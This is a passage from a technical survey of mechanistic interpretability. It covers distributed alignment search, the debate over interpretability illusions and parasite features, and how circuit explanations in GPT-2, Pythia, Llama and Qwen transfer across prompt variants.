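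To test whether the altered context was responsible, they selected 100 pairs that the faithfulness score misranked in the same way on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections, typically a single group, was enough.

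The ranking evidently depends on a few of the signals around a circuit. This is also true with resampling, where restoring signals corrected 49 of 50 errors, so activations from real prompts do not necessarily provide a suitable context. The figure of 96 needs some caution because the search tried up to 50 random sets of connections for each pair, and because a restored signal may carry part of the answer, which would help a circuit for reasons unrelated to distortion. It would be useful to know how often the same search overturns rankings that were already right.

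### Keeping interventions close to natural states

Methods like DAS learn where to intervene. Ordinary DAS training optimizes an intervention only to produce the right answer, even if it puts the network in an unnatural state. To discourage this, Grant and colleagues propose adding a counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which also trains the intervention to produce activations that resemble natural ones.

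Suppose an interchange intervention on the hierarchical equality task should leave the network with an equal left pair and an unequal right pair. The researcher collects ordinary inputs that have those two properties, runs the network on them and averages the activations. The average, $h_{CL}$, becomes the target for the intervened state $\hat{h}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}.$$

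The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as it. The weight $\epsilon$ sets how much these two terms count relative to getting the right answer.

In a Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance (EMD) between natural and intervened states without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). So at least some of the divergence was unnecessary for the intervention to work.

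Grant and colleagues also tried a version that applies only to the dimensions that hold the algorithm's variables. They trained a small network to classify artificial data into ten classes defined by two features. Training the alignment on the CL loss alone reduced the EMD along those features from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 0.99 either way. They then learned alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another group with different spacing. Alignments trained on the CL loss transferred better than those trained only on answers. Over 30 training runs, the EMD during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. This is a good reason to report divergence, although the setting was very simple.

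They acknowledge that the modified loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and that reducing divergence does not rule out an active hidden pathway. They have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful, and they tested the modified loss only on simple artificial tasks. The method also needs ordinary inputs with the right combination of values. In the language-model experiment, few existing prompts qualified, so they had to generate more.

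The target can also be a problem because it is an average of natural states. In the small network above, the average of the two class-A states was the one point between them that the network did not assign to class A. An intervention trained to reach that target would produce a state close to natural ones and still fail. Averaging should be safer when the states for a given combination of values form a single tight cluster, which researchers can check beforehand.

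*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* instead tried penalizing activity in later layers that is unusual among natural inputs with the intended answer. When GPT-2 small contained planted pathways that pushed neurons out of their usual range, ordinary DAS on the "he" or "she" task relied on them for at least 98% of its successes. With the penalty, that share fell to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when the researchers barred DAS from the part of the activation space that the model actually uses. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes came through the planted pathways.

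## Subspaces that pass causal tests without being used

A patch can change the output exactly as an algorithm predicts and still work through a connection that the network never makes on its own. This can happen when researchers patch along a direction in activation space that combines two others, one that separates the inputs and one that affects the output. Many claims rest on such tests. Grant and colleagues note that even researchers who find candidate features by other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, often use causal interventions as the final test.

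To patch along one direction, researchers replace the base input's value along a unit vector $v$ with the source input's value:

$$\hat{h} = h_b + \big(v\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS), Geiger and colleagues' method for learning where a variable is located, makes this intervention when the variable gets a single dimension. The vector $v$ both measures how the two inputs differ and sets the direction in which the activation moves. The formula does not require the network itself to connect these two roles.

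### A gender neuron that nothing reads

*Parasite Features* introduces the problem with a thought experiment about a language model that continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Some direction in one of the model's layers controls the number of the verb. The thought experiment adds a neuron to that layer whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same on every input.

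To put numbers on this, suppose that singular subjects give a value of −0.5 along the verb direction, and that the model says "are" above 0.2 and "is" below −0.2. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" then differ only in the added neuron. A researcher patches from the woman sentence into the man sentence:

| What the researcher patches | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Output |
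|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The gender neuron | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The verb direction | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The whole plane that contains both | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The direction halfway between them | 0 | 0.5 | **are** |

In the last row, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two sentences differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(1, 1)$ to the activation, and the difference in gender moves it along the verb direction. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb's number, which is false of this model by construction. Swapping the whole plane has no effect, though, which is a useful warning against that conclusion.

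### The 2023 illusion

An earlier version of the problem comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They called it an interpretability illusion. Their version combines a "causally disconnected" direction, which separates the inputs but which nothing downstream reads, with a "dormant" direction, which could steer the output but barely varies on ordinary inputs. They illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

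$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5. Patching $h_3$ would give the same output, but patching along this direction leaves $h_3$ at 1.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8) signal to the name movers (layers 9 to 11) whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it did not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal among this block's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on names and templates held out of training.

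Their main measure was the fractional decrease in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one:

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}.$$

A value of 0% means no change, and above 100% the patch makes the model favour the wrong name on average.

The block has 3,072 hidden neurons, but its output matrix maps their activity to only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity, the matrix's nullspace, therefore have no effect on anything later. The researchers split the learned direction into a part inside the nullspace and a remainder, then patched along the remainder alone. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later component, so there they removed the part that the name movers' attention does not read.

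| Patch | FLDD | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction unfaithful mainly because most of its effect disappears when they remove a component that provably does not affect the network's output. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. They also found that this direction is close to the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random vectors), and that the S-inhibition heads write to it. These findings are much better evidence that the network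 uses the direction than the change in output alone, because they identify the components that write and read the signal.

The MLP result could also mean that the block contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal but cancel each other out, in which case patching one of them would reveal something real. The researchers could not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely. When they replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

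They expect such a direction in any MLP block that lies between two communicating components. The block reads the residual stream that carries the signal, so its hidden neurons will tend to separate the two cases. The block's output matrix can also write in almost any direction, including the one that later components read. Probably not every such block takes part in the task.

The same mechanism may explain why ROME, a method that changes an MLP block's output matrix so that a model states a different fact, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that a one-dimensional intervention closely approximates these edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, and that it loses almost all its effect without its nullspace component. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

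### The reply from the developers of alignment search

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that ordinary inputs make activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that later layers ignore (the nullspace). A faithful direction will usually have a nullspace part too, so having one is not in itself a fault.

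They supported this by applying the nullspace test to $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as correct in the three-unit network. Its unit vector $(0,0,1)$ is the sum of $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

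The 20% figure, however, depends on whether the vector is rescaled before patching. The vector $(0,0.4,0.2)$ is shorter than a unit vector, and Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the patching formula then gives an output of exactly 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, $(0,2,1)$, and both remainders point along it. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. This still supports the general point that overlap with a nullspace is a poor definition of unfaithfulness.

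Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from real models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, on a task where GPT-2 small gets 91.6% right, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. They object that FLDD can be high even when the model's prediction doesn't change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still predicts the same name.

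This is a fair criticism of the measure, but less so of the result. On a prompt with the average logit difference of about 3.5, a decrease of 46.7% would cut the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components together produce the answer in IOI, so three components with effects of this size would reliably change it. Wu and colleagues' own experiments give this some support. When they applied DAS to the heads in layer 8 one at a time, every head had an IIA of about 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had found to carry the position signal. A low IIA for a single component is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't carry the signal.

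Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. To study factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that passes this test matches only a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and many directions might do that. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. By then Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, had become a co-author of the paper.

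Both sides accept the algebra and expect directions with large nullspace parts to be common in MLP blocks. They disagree about whether attention heads and MLP blocks are the right units of explanation. Both sides acknowledge that rotating the hidden units of the three-unit network makes the illusory direction look like the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues answer that in real models heads and MLP blocks do observably different work, so an explanation should not mix them freely. Wu and colleagues have no preferred set of units, and they consider a direction that controls the output a discovery about the network's causal structure, even if the network never uses it that way on ordinary inputs. They also disagree about whether a direction counts as a finding if intervening on it rarely flips the answer.

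I think the result with random weights is the most persuasive part of the exchange for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small solves IOI. If DAS can find the direction in a block that has learned nothing, finding it in the trained block is little evidence of what that block learned. Wu and colleagues' view may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output.

### The theorem on parasite features

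*Parasite Features* avoids the argument about nullspaces by dropping both special conditions in the 2023 version. The separating direction may carry information that the model uses for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, as the verb direction is. An alignment map creates a parasite feature when it joins two such directions that are causally unrelated in the model's own computation.

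The researchers do not formally define "causally unrelated", but they offer two signs that should usually be sufficient. The directions may concern unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number, or they may not interact in the model, so that moving along one does not change the point along the other at which the output switches.

Their theorem says when such a join is possible. Let $f(x)$ be a feature of the input that is either 0 or 1, and let the algorithm choose its output according to $f$. The theorem has three conditions, all at one layer:

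- **Steerability.** There is a unit vector $\psi_S$ and a threshold $\delta_S > 0$ such that the network gives the output for $f = 1$ whenever $h\cdot\psi_S > \delta_S$, and the output for $f = 0$ whenever $h\cdot\psi_S < -\delta_S$.
- **Discrimination.** There is a unit vector $\psi_D$ and a threshold $\delta_D > 0$ such that $h\cdot\psi_D > \delta_D$ for every input with $f = 1$, and $h\cdot\psi_D < -\delta_D$ for every input with $f = 0$.
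- **Sufficient separation.** The two vectors are not parallel, and

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S}{2\delta_D}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance along $\psi_S$ between an ordinary state and a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest distance of any ordinary state from zero along $\psi_S$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_D$ between two inputs of the same class. If all three conditions hold, some invertible linear map makes the network pass the interchange test for the algorithm, whether or not the network connects the feature to the output.

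The proof constructs the map. An invertible linear map can measure the difference between two inputs along one vector, $r$, and move the state along another, $w$, as long as $r\cdot w = 1$:

$$\hat{h} = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w.$$

Let $r = \psi_D$, and let $w$ be a mixture of $\psi_D$ and $\psi_S$ that moves the state by $\kappa$ along $\psi_S$ for each unit by which the base and source differ along $\psi_D$. When the base and source belong to the same class, the state moves by at most $\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, which is too little to reach a threshold if $\kappa < \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}/\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$. When they belong to different classes, it moves by more than $2\delta_D\kappa$, which is enough to cross from any starting point if $\kappa > (\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S)/2\delta_D$. The third condition guarantees that some $\kappa$ satisfies both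 bounds.

In the thought experiment, suppose the gender neuron's values lie within 0.05 of −1 or +1, and the values along the verb direction range from −0.6 to −0.4. With $\delta_D = 0.9$ and $\delta_S = 0.2$, the limits on $\kappa$ are 0.44 and 2, which leaves a wide range of allowed values.

A rotation has to measure and move along the same unit vector, so it cannot amplify the difference. A second theorem covers rotations, with stricter conditions. The classes must be farther apart, with $\delta_D > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S$, and the spread within a class, summed over both directions, must be less than $2\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. The numbers above satisfy these conditions too. Unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. Linear maps and rotations can also give spurious matches, but only if the states are arranged more favourably.

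The theorem also has an unstated premise, that the algorithm agrees with the network when nobody intervenes. This premise is necessary because, for inputs of the same class, the proof shows only that the intervention leaves the network's answer unchanged. The gender algorithm violates the premise because it predicts "are" for every sentence about a woman, while the model predicts "is". Testing pairs in which both subjects are women would expose this error. The same test would not catch an algorithm that gives the right answers on every ordinary input, so such an algorithm is more dangerous.

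### Gender agreement and two-digit addition

The researchers tested one case of each kind, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates. The intervention swaps the first of these two coordinates.

For gender agreement, they used Pythia-1B, a language model that handles both gender and number correctly. They trained the map on 400 sentence pairs to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs, intervening in the residual stream at the subject's last token. On 50 new pairs, the map had a strong effect across layers and worked best in layer 4. When both subjects in a pair had the same gender, the training target was no change, so the missing premise was not a problem in this experiment.

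Plain rotations generally did worse than the more flexible map in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, but not in GPT-2 medium, where the best rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 12, slightly more than the best flexible map did. This suggests that ordinary DAS may also find parasites, though the researchers leave the question open.

The MIB benchmark had proposed that language models carry a one when adding, which is a natural hypothesis, unlike the idea that they choose plural verbs for women. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations had failed to find a variable for the carry. Given "The sum of 27 and 64 is", the model answers 91, with a one carried from 7 + 4. The source sum, 18 + 11, has no carry, so patching that absence into the first sum should change the answer to 81. In layer 20, the more flexible map reliably produced such changes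 on new sums.

The ability to shift the answer by 10 is little evidence that the model uses this direction to carry, because the researchers could also train the same kind of map to shift the answer by amounts that no sensible algorithm for addition would carry. Patching between a sum that carries and one that does not could shift the answer by any $n$ from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each $n$. With $n = 7$, for example, the patched sum of 27 and 64 would be 84 instead of 91.

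They also ablated the two-dimensional subspace they had found with the map. Accuracy on ordinary sums was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after ablating random planes. About 45% of two-digit sums carry a one from the ones digits, so if the model depended on this plane for the carry, ablating it should have made roughly half of the answers wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that other components could have compensated for the loss, as backup heads do, but here the self-repair would have had to be almost perfect. A second copy of the carry elsewhere in the network would also explain the result. The ablation shows that the model can add without this plane, but the test with other values of $n$ is better evidence that the feature is parasitic. The same ablation can't be done for gender agreement, because the model doesn't perform that task.

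A third example used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". The adjectives should decide whether Llama-3.1-8B says "positive" or "negative", but the researchers trained a map to make the topic decide, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. Patching between topics multiplied the odds of the target word over the other word by about 37. The match was imperfect, because patching between two sentences on the same topic also shifted the odds, by a factor of about 4.

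### The landscape around the patched states

Accuracy is measured only at the points where the patches happened to land. Because the map uses two coordinates, the researchers could plot the whole plane. They chose points spread evenly across it, moved a randomly selected test prompt to each point, let the model continue, and recorded how much the output changed. They measured this change as the new answer minus the old one for addition, and as the shift in log-probability from singular to plural verbs for agreement.

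In both parasitic cases, the unpatched prompts form two clusters along one diagonal, and both clusters lie in a region where the output does not change. The output changes in the regions on either side, along the other diagonal. Moving a prompt from its cluster to the other therefore has no effect, just as swapping the whole plane had no effect in the thought experiment. The successful patch moves the prompt into a region that neither cluster occupies.

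The control was ordinary number agreement, which Pythia-1B does perform. With the same kind of map, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. Moving a prompt to the other cluster changed the verb.

The researchers emphasise that the separating and steering directions are at right angles in the parasitic landscapes. I would put more weight on where the clusters lie. The linear step can stretch the plane, so a right angle in the picture may not be one in the network's activations, but stretching cannot move a cluster from one output region to another. The diagnostic has passed only one faithful control, so we don't yet know how often it would reject a genuine feature.

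### What a high accuracy with a linear map is worth

A high IIA on new pairs of inputs shows that a linear intervention at that site can control the output according to some property of the source. This is possible whenever the layer separates the inputs by that property, some direction in the layer steers the output, and the states are suitably spaced. A probe could establish the first of these facts, and a steering vector the second. A high IIA also shows that one map can link the property to the steering direction, but it doesn't show that the network itself links them.

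A parasitic result doesn't rule out the algorithm either, because Llama-3.1-8B may well compute a carry elsewhere, perhaps in a form that no linear map can isolate.

Makelov and colleagues recommended running searches like DAS in the residual stream, and using more than the effect on the output to judge the role of any subspace they find. The first recommendation does not protect against parasites, which appeared in the residual stream in both the agreement and addition experiments. That leaves the second, which researchers can follow by checking which components write to a direction and which read it, ablating the direction, and swapping the whole subspace.

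Researchers can also train the same map to produce an output that no plausible algorithm would give, much as Hewitt and Liang train probes on random labels. If the implausible version scores as well as the original, the original IIA is weak evidence. This control takes little compute, since training the addition map for one layer took 95 minutes on an A40, an ordinary data-centre graphics card.

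## Explanations tested on inputs they were not found on

Researchers usually test an explanation on prompts from the same templates they used to find it, so a good score says little about other prompts. To define what it means for an explanation $E$ to carry over, write $p_E(x,i)$ for the output that $E$ predicts on input $x$ after intervention $i$, and $f(x,i)$ for the network's actual output. The average error on an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is

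$$d_E(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; i\sim\Pi}\Big[\,\big|\,p_E(x,i) - f(x,i)\,\big|\,\Big].$$

The explanation holds on $\mathcal{D}$ if this error is below some tolerance $t$. It fails on another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ if the error there is above $t$ under the same intervention distribution $\Pi$. For a circuit, the prediction is usually that ablating the rest of the model leaves the output unchanged. Because the error is an absolute value, a circuit can also fail by doing better than the model.

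### A lookup table and a rule

Suppose a researcher tests a network on the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The network could look up each answer in a stored table or apply the rule for addition, and both methods would give the same answers. Swapping in the first number from another sum doesn't distinguish them either, because the table also contains every pair that such a swap can produce. The researcher would have to intervene on something that only the rule uses, such as a carried 1.

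Now suppose the researcher believes the network uses a table and tries 12 + 5, which the table would not contain. The network answers 17, so the explanation has failed, for one of two possible reasons. The network may have applied the rule all along, in which case the explanation was wrong and the first 100 prompts could not show it. Or it may use a table for small sums and a rule for larger ones, in which case the explanation was right about the first 100 prompts but not about larger sums.

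A third possibility is that only the score's baseline has changed. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on both sets of prompts and the circuit's is 3.6. If the fully ablated model's logit difference is 0 on the old prompts, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If it is 3 on the new ones, faithfulness is 0.6/1 = 0.6, although the gap between the circuit and the full model is still 0.4.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this problem in real scores when they measured how far faithfulness was from 1 on single prompts. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, the distance was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and around 80 for some larger circuits. Such extreme values usually came from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was close to zero, so the formula divided by a tiny number. The raw gap between circuit and model tended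 to be smaller on these prompts. Some of the very large spread that Miller and colleagues found across individual IOI prompts may have the same cause, which would make it less damaging than it looks.

The replacement values can also change, for instance when researchers recompute a mean ablation's average on the new prompts. The choice of replacement values can matter a lot even when the prompts are fixed. Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of the same size, and mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% for zero ablation.

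### A test for the three diagnoses

The researcher first reports the raw values for the model, the circuit and the fully ablated model on both the old and new prompts. If the gap between the model and the circuit is larger on the new prompts, they look for an explanation that works on those prompts, then use the old prompts to intervene on the parts of the model that explanation involves.

| Diagnosis | Raw gap between model and circuit | Intervening on the new explanation's parts, on the old prompts |
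|---|---|---|
| The model switches mechanism | Grows | Makes no difference |
| The explanation was wrong, but the first prompts could not show it | Grows | Changes the output as the new explanation predicts |
| The baseline changed | Stays about the same | Not needed |

In the addition example, the researcher would find the part that carries a one in 17 + 25 and alter its value while the network computes 7 + 8. If the answer changes from 15 to 5, the network was using the rule on small sums too. Altering a value is safer than deleting it, because a network with both mechanisms might use the table when the rule is damaged. A network could also run both at once and add up their results, in which case it would rely on each to some degree.

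Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing new prompts through controlled shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. If the proposed mechanism is an addition rule, sums with larger numbers work, because the rule still applies to them but a table of small sums doesn't include them.

### The IOI circuit on changed prompts

An early study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), came close to running this test on the IOI circuit. It used the kind of prompt that Wang and colleagues had used to attack the model, with "Mary was happy" added in the middle so that both names occurred twice. In another set of prompts, "Mary" occurred three times. An algorithm that removes every repeated name would remove both names from these prompts, yet GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary". The researchers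 measured faithfulness as the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit found on these prompts | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | (the original) | |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The original circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Its score rose partly because the denominator shrank, but the raw gap also grew, from 0.36 below the model on the original prompts to 1.95 above it on the last set.

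Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation. The published circuit lets the duplicate token heads receive information from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because the original prompts had no second "Mary". Testing the circuit on the new prompts therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also a duplicate, and that signal is what makes these prompts hard. One S-inhibition head attended about equally to both repeated names in the full model but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit, which pushed the name movers towards "Mary". They named this S2 hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject.

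They then searched for a circuit on each new set of prompts. Both searches returned the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for each additional "Mary". Sharing heads would be weak evidence by itself, because Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks share most of their components. But the heads with the largest effects at each step were also the same, so the second diagnosis fits best. GPT-2 small seems to use one mechanism that detects repeated names wherever they occur, and the original circuit described only the case in its prompts.

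The researchers took the reuse as a sign that circuits generalise surprisingly well. That conclusion is fair for the heads, but the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The researchers found a partial answer in a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. Both the model and the new circuit also did better when "Mary" came first.

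### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer much more widely, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of sequence completion. In entity binding, a model is told which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and has to name the object in one of them. In sequence completion, it continues a list of names that appeared earlier in the prompt.

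Each variant kept the task and changed its complexity, syntax or vocabulary. IOI, for example, had versions with three people, with a passive verb, and with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. For every variant, the researchers used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections. They then compared two variants, $i$ and $j$, by running both circuits on the same 200 test prompts from $j$:

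$$\Delta_{i\to j} = \text{faithfulness}(C_j, D_j) - \text{faithfulness}(C_i, D_j).$$

The circuit from $i$ fails to transfer if it scores lower than $j$'s own circuit by more than sampling noise. To estimate that noise, the researchers repeatedly drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts and recorded the difference between the two scores. They used the 95th percentile of these differences, typically 5.6 percentage points, as the variant's noise floor. A shortfall had to exceed the larger of the two variants' floors. Both circuits are scored on the same prompts against the same baseline, so a shift in the baseline alone cannot produce a shortfall.

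It can still make the measurement useless. For one Qwen variant, which identifies boxes by colour, the fully ablated model scored almost as high as the intact one. The noise floor was about 122 percentage points, so the researchers excluded the only pair that included this variant, leaving 136 pairs across the three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
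|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs, but the other 35 gave similar results. Of those, 15 transferred in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither.

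Faithfulness can drop sharply on inputs a circuit was not found on. In one group of entity-binding variants, each prompt lists eight objects, and each variant's question is always about the object at the same position in the list. In Qwen, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who had tested only the first position might reasonably have concluded that the circuit explained entity binding in general.

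Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. One-way transfer is more ambiguous, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything that an easier one needs, or two different mechanisms may partly overlap. Every circuit was limited to the same number of connections, so a shared mechanism could also fail to transfer if some of its connections ranked just below the cutoff on one variant. The experiment shows that the circuits do not transfer, but not whether the model switched mechanisms or the explanation was incomplete from the start.

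Comparing the circuits' contents helps only a little in predicting whether they transfer. The median overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) defines "circuit drift" as a drop in similarity between a class's circuits in two domains, and "circuit entanglement" as different classes' circuits becoming too similar. On these figures, drift would not distinguish circuits that transfer in one direction from those that transfer in both.

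### One faithful circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested whether a high faithfulness score on a whole task can reveal or rule out a model's use of several mechanisms for that task. To do this, they deliberately mixed two tasks. They first found a circuit for each task alone and confirmed that it did badly on the other. Then they found a single circuit of the same size on an equal mixture of the two tasks and tested it on each task separately.

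| Tasks A and B (model) | A's circuit on A / B | B's circuit on A / B | Mixed circuit on A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and entity binding (Llama) | 0.92 / −0.17 | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| IOI and sequence completion (GPT-2 small) | 0.63 / 0.24 | −0.47 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Entity binding and sequence completion (Qwen) | 0.80 / 0.26 | −0.02 / 0.62 | 1.25 / 0.50 |

The mixed circuit is about as faithful on addition and on entity binding as the circuit dedicated to each task, although neither dedicated circuit explains the other task. Of its connections, 28% appear in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore largely a combination of the other two. Across all the mixtures tested, 88–99% of the connections appeared in at least one of the dedicated circuits.

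The score can't detect this because it only measures whether the circuit contains enough to do the task. On an addition or entity-binding prompt, the connections for that task produce the answer and those for the other task mostly do no harm, so both scores can be high even if no computation serves both tasks. The mixed circuit also kept only about 43% of the dedicated addition circuit's connections without losing faithfulness on addition, so a budget of 5% evidently leaves plenty of room for a second mechanism.

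The mixture did not have to be balanced. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on data that was 30% IOI reached 0.88 of the dedicated IOI circuit's score, and one found on data that was 40% IOI matched the dedicated circuit. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, the result held in seven of nine pairs. In one exception, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so merging does not always happen.

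As a remedy, the researchers propose clustering the prompts by which connections matter on each one, then finding a circuit for every cluster. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts, this produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed both ways, and in four of those pairs different clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The method can therefore generate hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, mainly when they differ a lot.

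### Averages over prompt templates

The usual search for a circuit averages each connection's importance over many prompts, often from several templates. This average can mislead if the model uses different circuits for different templates. Suppose connection $a$ has an importance of 1 on the first template and 0 on the second, connection $b$ has the reverse, and connection $c$ has 0.6 on both. With equal numbers of prompts, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so $c$ ranks first even though it is not the most important connection on either template. A connection that helps on one template as much as it hurts on the other would average to zero. If 90% of the prompts instead use the first template, $b$'s average drops to 0.1, and the search may leave it out of the circuit.

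Wu, Tonin and Cevher show that templates do use different circuits. To rule out noise in the search itself, they first built a more stable version of EAP-IG, which they call CEAP. Both methods move from the corrupted input to the clean one in $K$ steps and record the gradient $g_k$ at the start of each. If $a_k$ is the activation at that point, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

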